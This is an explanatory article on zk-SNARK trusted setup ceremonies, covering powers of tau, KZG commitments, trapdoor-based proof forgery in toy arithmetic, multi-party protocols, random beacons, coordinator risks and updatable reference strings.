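# Trusted setup ceremonies and the one-honest-participant assumption

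## What secret does a trusted setup leave behind?

A trusted setup is a procedure that turns a secret random number into the public parameters of a cryptographic proof system. Everyone who makes or checks a proof in that system uses these parameters. Nobody needs the secret number again, but anyone who still has a copy can forge proofs, so whoever runs the setup has to destroy it. A ceremony is a publicly recorded setup that several parties run together so that no single party ever holds the whole secret. Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private payments, and Ethereum, a blockchain that processes payments and runs programs, have both held ceremonies. The safety of the result depends on at least one participant having been honest.

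How much that claim requires depends on what the secret can do and on what "honest" means here. Explaining both takes a little mathematics.

### Proofs about private numbers

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Zcash uses such proofs so that the computers on its network can reject invalid payments without learning what is in them. *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Groth, 2016) lists the three properties that make such a proof useful. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that nobody can feasibly make an accepted proof of a false statement, although a prover with unlimited computing power could. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about the prover's private data, called the witness.

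A zk-SNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to verify and non-interactive, meaning that the prover sends one message and the verifier doesn't have to reply.

Before anyone can prove a claim, a programmer has to write the rules as a set of equations, called a circuit. Suppose the claim is "I know a number w for which w³ + w = 10". Its circuit has two multiplications, u = w·w and v = u·w, and a final condition, v + w = 10. The witness is w = 2, which gives u = 4 and v = 8. The circuit for a private payment is similar but has thousands of equations.

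A verifier who checked the equations one at a time would do work proportional to the circuit's length and would also see the witness. Proof systems avoid this by encoding the values in polynomials (expressions such as X² + 3) so that all the equations hold exactly when one identity between polynomials holds. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the numbers run up to about 2²⁵⁶ and the degree is 2²⁸, a test at a single random point misses a false identity with a probability of only about 2⁻²²⁸. The proof can be short largely because the verifier can test one point instead of checking every equation.

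The test works only if the prover cannot predict which point will be checked. A prover who knows the point can pick two different polynomials that happen to cross there. In an interactive proof, the verifier can reveal the point after the prover has fixed the polynomials. A one-message proof doesn't allow this, so many systems with short proofs put a random point into shared parameters, in a form that people can compute with but cannot read. Fuchsbauer's *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs* (2018) cites an older result that non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs are impossible without some shared string, unless the designer assumes an idealised random function instead.

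### Arithmetic on hidden numbers

Elliptic curves let people compute with a number they cannot read. Each curve used in these systems is a large finite set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. For a fixed point G, [x] denotes G added to itself x times. Computing [x] from x takes a few hundred steps, even when x has 256 bits, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover x from [x].

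Anyone who has [a] and [b] can add the points to get [a + b]. Anyone can also multiply a hidden number by a public one, since c·[a] = [ca]. But nobody can feasibly multiply two hidden numbers, that is, produce [ab] from [a] and [b] alone.

A pairing partly makes up for this. It is a function e that takes two points and returns an element of a third group that depends only on the product of the two hidden numbers. Practical systems draw the two inputs from different groups, which is why the points are written [a]₁ and [b]₂. To check whether ab = cd, a verifier compares e([a]₁, [b]₂) with e([c]₁, [d]₂). The output cannot be used as an input to another pairing, so a pairing can check one multiplication of hidden numbers but not a chain of them.

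With these tools the secret can finally appear. A structured reference string (SRS) is a set of public parameters that somebody computed from a secret number, the trapdoor, usually written τ (tau). The commonest kind, powers of tau, consists of the points

[1]₁, [τ]₁, [τ²]₁, …, [τᵈ]₁ together with [1]₂ and [τ]₂.

The number of powers sets a ceiling on the degree of the polynomials, and so on how complicated a statement the system can handle.

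In *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* (2010), Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg used such a string to build the scheme now known as the KZG commitment, after their initials. It lets a prover commit to a polynomial p by publishing one point, C = [p(τ)]₁, without knowing τ. For example, to commit to X² + 3, the prover takes [τ²]₁ from the string and adds three copies of [1]₁.

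Later the prover can open the commitment at any place z, which means proving that p(z) = y. If the claim is true, p(X) − y is zero at z, and a polynomial that is zero at z divides by X − z with no remainder. Call the quotient q(X). The proof is the single point W = [q(τ)]₁, and the verifier checks that

e(C − [y]₁, [1]₂) = e(W, [τ − z]₂).

Written with scalars instead of curve points, this equation is p(τ) − y = q(τ)·(τ − z). The verifier can build [τ − z]₂ from the string and the public z, so the verifier doesn't need τ either. Kate and his co-authors remark that after the setup the secret key, which they also call a trapdoor, "is not required in the rest of the scheme".

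### A forged opening, in small numbers

This example uses arithmetic modulo 101 and shows the hidden numbers openly. Let τ = 4, so the string hides 1, 4 and 16, and let p(X) = X² + 3. The commitment to p hides p(4) = 16 + 3 = 19. With numbers this small, anyone could find τ by trying them all, so real systems use numbers of roughly 256 bits.

An honest prover opens the commitment to p(X) = X² + 3 at z = 2, where p(2) = 7. The quotient is (X² + 3 − 7)/(X − 2) = X + 2, which the prover evaluates from the string as 4 + 2 = 6. The verifier checks that 19 − 7 = 6·(4 − 2), which holds because both sides equal 12.

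Now suppose the prover wants to claim p(2) = 9. Dividing X² + 3 − 9 by X − 2 gives X + 2 with a remainder of −2, so no polynomial quotient exists and a prover who has only the string cannot construct a proof. A prover who knows that τ = 4 can skip the polynomials and solve the verifier's equation, 19 − 9 = W·(4 − 2), to get the proof W = 5. The verifier checks that 10 = 10 and accepts.

The same forgery works for values other than 9. For the false value 10, the proof is 55, because 55·2 = 110, which is 9 modulo 101, and 19 − 10 = 9. The forger used only the commitment and τ, not p, so anyone with the trapdoor can open someone else's commitment to any value.

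The same numbers show why people without the trapdoor can rely on the scheme. Anyone who could produce both the true proof for 7 and the false one for 9 could subtract them to get 6 − 5 = 1, then divide by the difference of the claimed values, 9 − 7 = 2. The result is 1/2, or 51 modulo 101, which equals 1/(τ − z). In general, two conflicting openings at the same place always yield the point [1/(τ − z)]₁. Someone who knows τ can compute this point with a single division, but a standard hardness assumption, the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption, holds that nobody can feasibly compute it from the powers of tau alone. Kate and colleagues base the binding property of their commitment on this assumption.

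Anyone who can forge an opening can easily forge a proof. zkSecurity's *Variants of KZG* names Plonk and Sonic as proof systems built on KZG. In both, the prover commits to polynomials that encode the witness. The verifier then asks for the polynomials' values at a random point and checks whether those values satisfy the circuit's identity. A forger can make up values that satisfy the identity and forge openings to match.

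Groth's system has no KZG openings of this kind, but its trapdoor also lets whoever holds it forge proofs. Cryptographers establish zero knowledge by describing a simulator, an algorithm that uses the trapdoor to produce convincing proofs without a witness. If these proofs look exactly like real ones, then real proofs contain no information about the witness. But the simulator can also produce proofs of false statements, which have no witness. Fuchsbauer concludes that the parameters of a SNARK always contain a backdoor. The privacy proof relies on the same trapdoor that makes forgery possible, so no choice of parameters can remove it from systems of this type.

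### What a leak breaks

A leaked τ breaks soundness completely. In Zcash, anyone who learned it could counterfeit money, because a forged proof passes the same check as a genuine one, and since the payment is private, the people checking it cannot see the amounts. Electric Coin Company, which develops Zcash, called the secret "toxic waste" in *How To Generate SNARK Parameters Securely*, written while it was preparing the first ceremony, because the secret is an unwanted by-product of making the parameters and must be contained and destroyed.

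The same post assures users that the secret cannot violate anyone's privacy. This is right if the string was computed correctly and the secret leaked only afterward. Groth's definition of zero knowledge requires that even an attacker who has the trapdoor can do no better than guessing at whether a proof is real or simulated. So a leak years later does not expose the people who made honest proofs before it.

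A deliberately malformed string is more dangerous. Fuchsbauer describes an attack that Campanelli, Gennaro, Goldfeder and Nizzardo published in 2017 on a scheme for selling information over Bitcoin. The seller, who had the solution to a Sudoku puzzle, first proved to the buyer that an encrypted file contained it. The buyer generated the parameters for the proof, which protected against a cheating seller. But a buyer who deliberately generated them incorrectly could learn something about the solution from the proof before paying.

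The remedy is to check the string before using it, which pairings make possible. RareSkills' *Trusted Setup*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a test that compares e([τⁱ]₁, [τ]₂) with e([τⁱ⁺¹]₁, [1]₂) for each pair of neighbouring points. In the small example, this means confirming that 4·4 = 16·1. Fuchsbauer proved that with a check of this sort, privacy survives even if an attacker controlled the whole setup. The result covers five SNARK constructions, including Groth's, though for one of the five the designers have to add four points to the string before anyone can check it. The proof assumes that nobody can produce a well-formed string without knowing τ. For Zcash as a whole, he offers an informal argument rather than a proof, and its conclusion agrees with the company's assurance.

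However, checking the form of the string does not protect soundness, because a well-formed string passes whether its maker kept τ or destroyed it.

### Strings with and without a trapdoor

Some proof systems need only a uniform string, which is random and has no internal structure. Anyone can generate such a string in public, from the digits of π or by hashing a fixed input with a standard function, so there is good reason to think that nobody planted a trapdoor in it. This is called a transparent setup.

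Hashing doesn't work for powers of tau. A hash function can pick a random point on the curve without anyone knowing the number behind it, but the next point in the string has to hide the square of that number, and computing it requires knowing the number. Fuchsbauer notes that there is no known way to create even the sequence [1], [τ], [τ²] without knowing τ. So the secret has to exist at some moment, at least in pieces.

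Strings with a trapdoor differ in how often people must repeat the setup. Groth's system needs a circuit-specific setup. Its string encodes the equations of one circuit, so a developer who changes a rule needs a new string and has a new secret to dispose of. A universal setup, which Plonk uses, serves any circuit up to a certain size. *Perpetual Powers of Tau*, a ceremony that has been running since 2019, has produced more than 530 million powers, enough for circuits of up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) constraints. *Layer 2 Coordinated Trusted Setup for Continuous CRS Generation* (2026) explains that developers can also start from a universal powers-of-tau string and derive the parameters for their own circuit from it. They then have a smaller circuit-specific setup to run each time, but it still involves a secret.

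### Why designers put up with it

People tolerate a trusted setup because the proofs are tiny. A proof in Groth's system is three curve points, however large the circuit, and the verifier checks it with three pairings plus work proportional to the length of the public statement. On BLS12-381, a widely used curve, three points take up 192 bytes. Pinocchio, an earlier pairing-based system, used eight points per proof and eleven pairings to check it.

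KZG has the same appeal. On that curve, a commitment takes 48 bytes and an opening another 48, whether the polynomial has three coefficients or 2²⁸. If someone committed to the larger polynomial with an ordinary hash and had to reveal all of it to prove a single value, they would send about 8.6 gigabytes. Better transparent schemes avoid sending the whole polynomial, but their proofs are still larger than KZG's. Saving a few hundred bytes per proof adds up on a blockchain, where every computer on the network may have to download and check every proof.

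*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents a system for auditing machine-learning models without seeing inside them. Its designers considered two commitment schemes, KZG and a transparent one based on inner-product arguments. They acknowledge that the transparent scheme would also work, but they chose KZG because its proofs are smaller. It also helped that a suitable string already existed, from a ceremony with 75 active participants. Reusing a string makes the risk easier to accept because the team does not have to run its own setup.

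Designers who start from a transparent system often still end up with a trapdoor. According to *Proof Size of Pairing-based SNARKs*, a post on the Vac group's research forum, Groth's system is now mainly used to compress STARK proofs, which are transparent but large. The developer proves in Groth's system that a valid STARK proof exists, and publishes only this smaller proof. Anyone who holds the trapdoor for Groth's system can then forge the result, even if the STARK proof is sound. The post also notes that Groth's system would not withstand a quantum computer, a weakness that even a well-run setup would not fix.

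### What "honest" has to mean

In a ceremony, each of n participants multiplies a secret of their own into τ, so recovering τ takes all n secrets. The one-honest-participant assumption, or 1-of-n, is that at least one participant was honest, though nobody has to know which one. If the assumption holds, the other n − 1 cannot recover τ even if they pool everything they have. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, writes in *How do trusted setups work?* (2022) that people often regard a well-run setup with hundreds of participants as "close enough to trustless".

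Sources differ on what the honest participant must do. Buterin says they must not publish their secret, RareSkills says they must delete it, and Electric Coin Company requires that one participant "successfully destroys" their piece. These requirements cover only the end of the process, but a participant can fail earlier. To be honest in the full sense, a participant must draw an unpredictable secret, follow the protocol, and neither keep nor leak a copy.

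A participant's secret must first be unpredictable, because deleting it is useless if an attacker can guess it. Suppose a participant's random-number generator started from one of 2³² possible seeds. Even if the participant wipes the disk and destroys the machine, an attacker can try all four billion or so seeds, compute the contribution each would have produced, and compare it with the public record.

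A participant executes the step correctly by multiplying each point in the previous participant's string by the right power of their own secret. If a program draws a good secret but a bug makes it multiply by 1 instead, the string doesn't change.

The requirement to keep and leak nothing covers backups, malware and anything else that lets a copy survive, so a conscientious person with a compromised laptop does not count as honest here. Intentions don't matter, and even a person with bad motives counts as honest if they do all three things.

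Of the three, other people can check only correct execution, by using pairings to verify that each new string follows from the last. They cannot detect a weak random number or a hidden copy of the secret from the points. Electric Coin Company acknowledged before its first ceremony that there would be "no way to confirm, after the fact", that the plan had worked.

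## How does a ceremony hide the secret from everyone?

In a ceremony, participants pass a string of points from one to the next, and each changes the number hidden in it without learning that number. *SoK*, a survey of more than 40 setups by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, distinguishes the ceremony from the protocol, the purely mathematical specification that the participants follow. The core of the protocol is simple enough to work through by hand.

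### Three participants and one product

The starting string uses the publicly known value τ = 1, so all its points are the same. The first participant draws a random secret s, then multiplies the first point by s, the second by s², the third by s³ and so on. This turns a string that hides the powers of any τ into one that hides the powers of s·τ, because s²·τ² = (s·τ)². The participant needs only s and the points they received.

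Here are three participants with the secrets 3, 7 and 5. The arithmetic is modulo 101, and the table shows the hidden numbers openly.

| Participant | Secret | Multipliers | String afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3, 9, 27 | 3, 9, 27 |
| 2 | 7 | 7, 49, 40 | 21, 37, 70 |
| 3 | 5 | 5, 25, 24 | 4, 16, 64 |

For example, participant 2 multiplies the second entry by 49 and gets 9·49 = 441, which is 37 modulo 101. The final string contains the powers of τ = 3·7·5 = 105, which is 4 modulo 101, the same trapdoor as in the forged opening earlier.

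Suppose participants 1 and 3 pool their secrets. They know τ is 3·5 = 15 times participant 2's secret, which could be any number from 1 to 100. Because 101 is prime, multiplying those 100 numbers by 15 gives each non-zero value exactly once, so every non-zero value of τ is still equally likely.

The colluders also have the public string, which determines τ, but in a real ceremony they would have to extract τ from a curve point. The most they can do is remove their own secrets. Since 15·27 is 1 modulo 101, they can multiply the entries of the final string by 27, 27² and 27³, which turns (4, 16, 64) into (7, 49, 40). This is the string participant 2 would have made alone. The colluders are therefore no better off than an outsider trying to break a setup that participant 2 ran alone, even if there are a thousand of them. The honest participant's position in the order doesn't matter either.

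Once participant 2 has deleted the 7, it's too late to corrupt them. Wang and her co-authors call this forward secrecy.

### What everyone can check

This reasoning assumes that participants 1 and 3 followed the protocol, which colluders have no reason to do. So each participant must publish a short proof along with the new string. *Lite-PoT* (Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) requires three checks of each contribution: that the participant knows the secret they used, that the string has the correct structure, and that the secret is not zero.

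Without the knowledge check, participant 3 could discard the string (21, 37, 70) and publish the powers of 11, (11, 20, 18), instead. This string is well formed, and participant 3 knows its trapdoor. The knowledge check requires them to prove that they know the factor that turns the old first entry, 21, into the new one, 11. Here that factor is 39, since 39·21 = 819, which is 11 modulo 101. But in a real ceremony the 21 is hidden inside a point, so the cheater cannot work out the factor.

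Participants commonly prove such knowledge with a method devised by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr. Suppose participant 3 is honest and has multiplied 21 by 5 to get 4. They pick a throwaway random number, say 10, and publish 10·21, which is 8. Hashing the public data then gives an unpredictable challenge, say 6, and they answer with 10 + 6·5 = 40. Anyone can check that 40·21 and 8 + 6·4 both equal 32 modulo 101, though in practice the check uses points. The throwaway number keeps the answer from revealing the 5. Someone who could answer two different challenges for the same throwaway number could compute the secret from the two answers, so only a person who knows the secret can answer reliably.

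This proof covers only the first entry. A participant could still put anything in the later ones, and comparing neighbouring points one pair at a time would take millions of pairings for a long string. Verifiers instead choose a random number ρ after they have seen the string, and check all the entries at once. For three points P₁, P₂ and P₃, the equation is

e(P₁ + ρP₂ + ρ²P₃, [1]₂) = e([1]₁ + ρP₁ + ρ²P₂, [τ]₂).

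Each term on the left should be τ times the matching term on the right. For the string (4, 16, 64) and ρ = 2, the left side is 4 + 32 + 256 = 292, and the right side is (1 + 8 + 64)·4 = 292. If someone had changed the 64 to 65, the left side would be 296 and the check would fail. A bad string can pass for a few values of ρ, but with 256-bit numbers the chance of picking one is negligible.

A contribution of 0 passes both of these checks. The participant knows their secret, and (0, 0, 0) has the right structure because every power of 0 is 0. But it erases all the earlier secrets, and no later participant can undo this, since anything multiplied by 0 is still 0. Everyone would then know that τ is 0. Verifiers therefore also reject any string whose first point is the zero point of the curve.

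### Fixed participants and sealed secrets

General methods for computing jointly on private inputs existed long before these ceremonies, but Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues (2015), in *Secure Sampling of Public Parameters for Succinct Zero Knowledge Proofs*, found that they required too much computation and communication for this job. Some of these methods use logic gates, and translating curve arithmetic into them would have increased the number of gates by up to five orders of magnitude. Practical methods that tolerate a dishonest majority, staying secure even if all but one of the participants cheat, needed a number of communication rounds proportional to the depth of the computation. That depth was more than several hundred thousand.

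In this protocol, each participant first publishes a commitment, which fixes their secret without revealing it. The participants then multiply in their committed secrets one after another. Without the commitments, the last participant could bias the result, for example by trying about a million secrets and keeping one that gives a final point whose encoding ends in twenty zero bits. The commitments prevent this search because everyone has to choose their secret before seeing any results.

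Ben-Sasson and his colleagues proved that if at least one of n participants is honest and the protocol finishes, the parameters have the correct random distribution and nobody learns anything except the parameters themselves. Anyone can check the published messages afterward. For Zerocash, the academic design that Zcash grew out of, the protocol takes 3n + 3 rounds, and each participant's computer runs for 14,124 seconds (almost four hours).

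Requiring the protocol to finish is a real limitation, because any participant can stop it by sending a wrong message or none at all. The others can tell who did it, but they don't get their parameters. Wang and colleagues add that a participant can bias the output by forcing a restart when they dislike the way it is going. Participants also had to be chosen in advance, stay available to the end, and guard their secrets and hardware throughout. According to *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol*, a post by Electric Coin Company, these requirements kept the ceremony from growing beyond a handful of people.

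### Joining, leaving and a random beacon

*Scalable Multi-party Computation for zk-SNARK Parameters in the Random Beacon Model* (Bowe, Gabizon and Miers, 2017) dropped the commitments. A participant can download the latest string, multiply in a secret, upload the result, delete the secret and leave. Nobody has to list the participants beforehand, and if someone disappears, the next person can continue from the last valid string.

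People still have to take turns, because each needs the string that the previous one produced. *Guaranteed Output in O(√n) Rounds for Round-Robin Sampling Protocols* (Cohen, Doerner and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of turns by dividing n participants into about √n committees. The members of each committee jointly do the work of one participant, so the number of rounds grows with √n instead of n, which would matter in a ceremony with a million participants.

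Dropping the commitments brings back the last participant's advantage. Bowe and his co-authors countered this with a random beacon, a source of public random values that nobody can know before a set time. After the last participant has finished, the coordinator multiplies the beacon's value into the string. The last participant then has no reason to search for a secret that gives a result they like, because the beacon will change that result unpredictably.

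For the Sapling ceremony, which Zcash held for a later upgrade, the organisers chose a future Bitcoin block in advance. *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation* (Bottinelli, 2020) describes how they then applied the hash function SHA-256 to that block's hash 2⁴² times in a row (about 4.4 trillion) and used the result as the beacon. Bitcoin miners have some influence over block hashes because they can discard blocks, but such a long computation makes it hard for them to find out in time whether a block would produce a beacon they want. *zkLogin* (2024), a system for using existing web logins with blockchain accounts, instead took values from drand, a public service that releases random numbers at regular intervals.

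Bowe and colleagues proved that their protocol is secure even if an attacker has some limited influence on the beacon. They also proved that Groth's system keeps knowledge soundness when the protocol generates its parameters, meaning that anyone who produces an accepted proof must know a witness. They proved this second result in the generic group model, an idealisation in which attackers can add and compare curve points but cannot exploit the way a computer represents them.

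### One phase for everybody and one for each circuit

The 2017 protocol also splits the work into two phases. Phase 1 produces the reusable powers of tau, and phase 2 uses them to derive the parameters for one circuit.

Bottinelli explains the split with a small polynomial, 3x + 1, standing in for a circuit. Phase 1 has produced [τ], so anyone can compute the polynomial's hidden value at τ, 3·[τ] + [1], without knowing τ. If τ = 4, the hidden value is 13. In phase 2, participants multiply new secrets into this point, one after another. If their secrets are 2 and 9, the hidden value goes from 13 to 26 and then to 234, which is 32 modulo 101. Phase 1 takes so much computation because a real circuit needs millions of powers of τ, so projects like to share it.

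Groth's actual parameters involve four secret numbers, τ, α, β and δ. Bingol's *Multi-party Setup Ceremony for Generating Tokamak zk-SNARK Parameters* gives the formulas. In phase 1, each participant contributes to τ, and to α and β, which multiply some of the powers of τ. Anyone can then add the resulting points in the proportions that the circuit's equations prescribe. In phase 2, each participant contributes to δ by dividing the circuit's points by a secret of their own. This division prevents a prover from using these points in parts of the proof where they don't belong. δ starts at 1, so if a project skips the phase 2 contributions, everybody knows δ.

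Each phase needs its own honest participant, though not necessarily the same person, so adding up the contributors across both phases is misleading. DeGate, a cryptocurrency exchange, took its phase 1 string from number 71 in the *Perpetual Powers of Tau* sequence, but Wang and colleagues list only five contributors for its phase 2. If those five colluded, the setup would be insecure even if phase 1 had honest participants. The workload may partly explain the low number, since each contributor had to handle 370 gigabytes of data and spend 14 hours on it.

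### Security without the beacon

A secure beacon is hard to build. *Snarky Ceremonies* (Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem with each option. Miners can bias block hashes. Threshold signatures, which a group produces jointly, require a complex setup ceremony of their own, and functions designed to be slow to compute require specialised hardware. The researchers therefore asked whether a ceremony needs a beacon at all.

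Earlier proofs required the ceremony to be equivalent to an ideal process in which a trusted party draws perfectly random parameters. A last participant who picks a string ending in twenty zeros violates this standard, even though they are no closer to knowing τ. Kohlweiss and colleagues required only that participants cannot forge proofs afterward. By their definition, if the string passes its checks and every phase had at least one honest contribution, nobody can convince an honest verifier without knowing a witness. They proved that Groth's system with the 2017 ceremony meets this standard, with or without a beacon.

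Bias in the final trapdoor does no harm. Suppose an honest participant's secret is s, and a cheater who has seen the resulting string picks x to give the final trapdoor s·x some convenient pattern. The cheater has to know x to pass the knowledge check. If they could then recover s·x from the final string, they could divide by x to get s. They could therefore also have broken the honest participant's string, which everyone assumes is infeasible. Cohen and colleagues proved a version of this for KZG commitments and found essentially no loss of security. They also point out that some bias is unavoidable, because a 1986 theorem by Richard Cleve implies that when most participants may be dishonest, a protocol that always finishes must let them influence the result. The 2015 protocol avoided this kind of influence, but any participant could stop the ceremony.

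The 2021 proof idealises hash functions as perfectly random. It also relies on the algebraic group model, an idealisation in which attackers can only make new curve points by combining points they have already seen. The proof also covers an attack that the 2017 analysis had not considered. Attackers in a real ceremony see other participants' proofs of knowledge and might try to reuse something from them. Kohlweiss and colleagues slightly changed the proof of knowledge and showed that the new version withstands this attack.

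Zero knowledge doesn't depend on an honest participant. Fuchsbauer's result implied this, and Kohlweiss and colleagues confirm it for the ceremony. *A multi-party protocol for constructing the public parameters of the Pinocchio zk-SNARK* (Bowe, Gabizon and Green, 2017) had already given a similar guarantee for the protocol behind Zcash's first parameters.

### Can a beacon stand in for the honest participant?

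Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim for beacons, writing that the 2017 protocol is secure "even if all the participants are malicious", as long as the beacon is secure. Their table of protocols lists it as tolerating n corrupt participants and most of the others as tolerating n − 1.

The claim is wrong if "secure" means that nobody can learn τ. In the worked example, the secrets 3, 7 and 5 give τ = 4. If a perfect beacon then produces 10 and the coordinator multiplies it in, the new trapdoor is 40. If all three participants collude, they can combine their secrets to get 4, then multiply by the public 10 to get 40. The beacon's value has to be public so that others can check that the coordinator applied it correctly. If it were secret, the beacon would be another participant, and somebody would have to trust whoever ran it.

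A beacon does limit bias. The three colluders could not have made τ a particular number, or made the string end in a particular pattern, because they had to finish before the 10 was known. But to forge proofs they only need to know the trapdoor, and a beacon cannot stop them from learning it.

The other sources support this reading. According to Electric Coin Company's post, the 2017 protocol still requires one honest participant. Kohlweiss and colleagues treat the beacon in their proof as "an additional malicious party", whose contribution adds no secrecy. Wang and colleagues themselves write in their introduction that all parties must collude to reconstruct τ, which implies that they can reconstruct it if they all collude.

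Bottinelli makes a related mistake when he presents the beacon as the solution to a participant who discards the earlier contributions and starts again with their own secret. The remedy for this attack is the knowledge check. Even after the beacon is applied, a cheater who has substituted the powers of 11 can multiply 11 by the public 10 to get the final secret.

### What a coordinator can get away with

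A coordinator publishes the starting string, decides whose turn it is, checks each contribution, applies the beacon, prepares the circuit's points between the phases and publishes the transcript. Bottinelli notes that none of these steps involves a secret, and Bingol adds that anyone can recompute them from the transcript. So a dishonest coordinator cannot learn τ if the published chain includes an honest contribution in each phase. They also cannot tamper with a string without failing one of the checks.

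The coordinator can leave people out, though. Suppose the coordinator is working with participants 1 and 3, and participant 2 sends in an honest contribution. The coordinator ignores it and gives participant 3 the string (3, 9, 27) instead. Participant 3 multiplies in the 5 and returns (15, 23, 42). Every check passes, because this is a valid ceremony with two participants, and both of them know that τ = 15. The transcript contains no trace of participant 2, who can discover the omission only by looking for their own contribution.

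A coordinator can also lose the records or take them offline. Wang and colleagues found that many projects had not kept the intermediate strings, and some had not even kept the final ones, so nobody can now check what happened. They drew up five properties an ideal ceremony should have, including open participation and no reliance on a central coordinator. None of the ceremonies they studied had all five.

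*Powers-of-Tau to the People* (Nikolaenko, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2022) replaces the coordinator with a program on Ethereum. The program checks each contribution, and the blockchain makes it hard to exclude anyone. But computation on Ethereum is expensive. Ng and colleagues report that one contribution to a string of about a thousand powers costs around $315 in fees, while a planned Ethereum upgrade, proto-danksharding, needed between 4,096 and 32,768 powers.

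Ng and colleagues' own system, Lite-PoT, lowers the cost by postponing the most expensive check. The program immediately verifies that the contributor knows their secret, but accepts the string's structure without checking it. Anyone who finds an error can submit a short proof of it, and the program then reverts to the last valid string. This makes strings of up to 32,768 powers practical, provided that somebody looks for errors. To lower the cost further, contributors can send their strings to an operator, who combines them into a single update. The operators don't have to be trustworthy, since the security model allows an attacker to control all of them and all but one of the contributors.

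## What do you gain by contributing yourself?

Participants in a ceremony know whether they themselves were honest, while everyone else has to assume it. If a participant draws a good secret, multiplies it in correctly and deletes it, and the final string includes that contribution, then the one-honest-participant assumption holds. The participant knows this even if all the others are one person using many names. Wang and colleagues therefore invite anyone who trusts nobody else in a ceremony to add their own contribution.

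The argument is valid as long as the mathematics holds, but it only removes the need to trust the other participants. You still have to trust quite a few other things.

### What the contributor still relies on

Contributors have a lot of control over their own randomness. A hundred rolls of an ordinary die give about 258 bits, enough for a 256-bit secret. In the ceremony for *zkLogin*, participants could type random text or move the cursor to supply some of the randomness. This helps only if the program uses what they supply. A malicious program could ignore their input and use a number its author already knows, and the public checks would not catch this.

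The contributor also relies on whoever wrote the software. Wang and colleagues found that many projects had not documented their ceremonies well enough for an outsider to write a separate program, so participants had to use the organisers' code. The zkLogin team offered a choice of two open-source programs, one that ran in the browser and one that ran in a Docker container, a package that behaves the same way on different computers. The team considered the Docker option more transparent. A browser runs whatever code the website sends, so participants who have read the published code still have to trust the site to send them the same code.

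Malware on the contributor's computer could copy the secret while it is in use. The secret has to stay in memory for the whole calculation because every point needs a different power of it. For a very long string, the calculation can take most of a day. Wang and his co-authors recommend using a machine that never connects to any network, which rules out contributing through an ordinary web page.

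Contributors only have to satisfy themselves that no copy of their secret survives in a backup or a temporary file. Proving that to other people is much harder, so to everyone else a careful contributor looks the same as any other participant.

The last condition, inclusion, takes work more than trust. The contributor has to find their own string in the public transcript, check that every later contribution builds on it, and compare the end of the chain with the string in the software that verifiers run. In the earlier example, participant 2 published (21, 37, 70). Besides finding this string on the list, they need to check participant 3's proof, which links the 21 to the final 4, because a coordinator could list participant 2's string and then continue from participant 1's instead. Ng and colleagues point out that in a ceremony with M contributors, each contributor has to check every knowledge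 proof after their own, so an early participant has to check nearly M of them.

### Strings that anyone can update

Nobody can contribute once a ceremony has closed. In 2018, Groth, Kohlweiss, Maller, Meiklejohn and Miers proposed a way around this in *Updatable and Universal Common Reference Strings with Applications to zk-SNARKs*. Anyone can add randomness to their updatable string at any time, even after people have started using it. Soundness holds if at least one of the updaters was honest. Because the string is also universal, one honest update covers every circuit up to the size limit.

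Kohlweiss and colleagues describe such a system with two algorithms. Update takes the current string, multiplies in a fresh secret, and returns the new string with a proof that the update was correct. VerifySRS checks a string against all the update proofs so far and accepts or rejects it. For example, if someone updates (4, 16, 64) with the secret 2, the multipliers are 2, 4 and 8, and the new string is (8, 64, 7). The proof shows that the updater knows the factor that turns 4 into 8. Anyone who colluded to learn the old trapdoor, 4, doesn't know the new one. A single honest update therefore repairs the string for future use, even if every earlier contributor was dishonest.

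The security definition is the single-phase version of the one Kohlweiss and colleagues use for ceremonies. An attacker who makes every update before and after a single honest one must still be unable to forge a proof.

Groth's 2016 system does not fit this model, because its phase 2 string contains sums of powers. In the small example from the previous section, the circuit's point hides 3τ + 1, which is 13 when τ is 4. If someone doubles τ, the point should hide 25. That requires multiplying 13 by 25/13, and nobody can work out that factor without knowing τ. The updater could rebuild the point from the phase 1 string, where τ and 1 are separate, but the new point would contain none of the secrets that people had added in phase 2. Publishing the separate pieces in phase 2 would let a cheating prover combine them in ways the circuit forbids. So people can keep updating δ, the phase 2 secret,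 but τ is fixed once phase 2 begins.

A string that contains only separate powers avoids this problem, but the 2018 construction's universal string grew with the square of the circuit's size. A circuit with a million gates would have needed on the order of a trillion points. Sonic, published the following year, needs a string that grows only in proportion to the circuit's size. Marlin and Plonk then made the proofs smaller. In both, the developer describes the circuit with polynomials and publishes commitments to them. Anyone can compute these commitments from the universal string, so a new circuit doesn't create a new secret.

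The table uses the proof sizes that Wang and colleagues list, converted to bytes for the curve BLS12-381.

| System | Proof | Size | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth (2016) | 3 points | 192 bytes | new phase 2 for each circuit |
| Sonic (2019) | 20 points, 16 numbers | 1,472 bytes | universal, updatable |
| Marlin (2019) | 13 points, 8 numbers | 880 bytes | universal, updatable |
| Plonk (2019) | 7 points, 7 numbers | 560 bytes | universal, updatable |

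A Plonk proof is almost three times as long as a Groth16 proof, which helps explain why many projects still run a phase 2 for every circuit.

### A contribution in practice

Perpetual Powers of Tau is a phase 1 string with no planned last contributor. Semaphore, an Ethereum project for proving group membership anonymously, started it. According to Wang and colleagues, each contributor downloads 97 gigabytes, computes for almost a day on a fast machine, and uploads 49 gigabytes. Contributors should verify the string they receive before they draw their secret, but in practice the coordinator checks it and participants can skip this step.

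A project can copy the string after any contribution and run its own phase 2 from there. *zkLogin* started from challenge 81, the file the 81st contributor would have received, which contained the first 80 contributions. It applied the beacon and then derived the points for its circuit, which has about 1.1 million constraints. More than 100 outside contributors then took part in phase 2.

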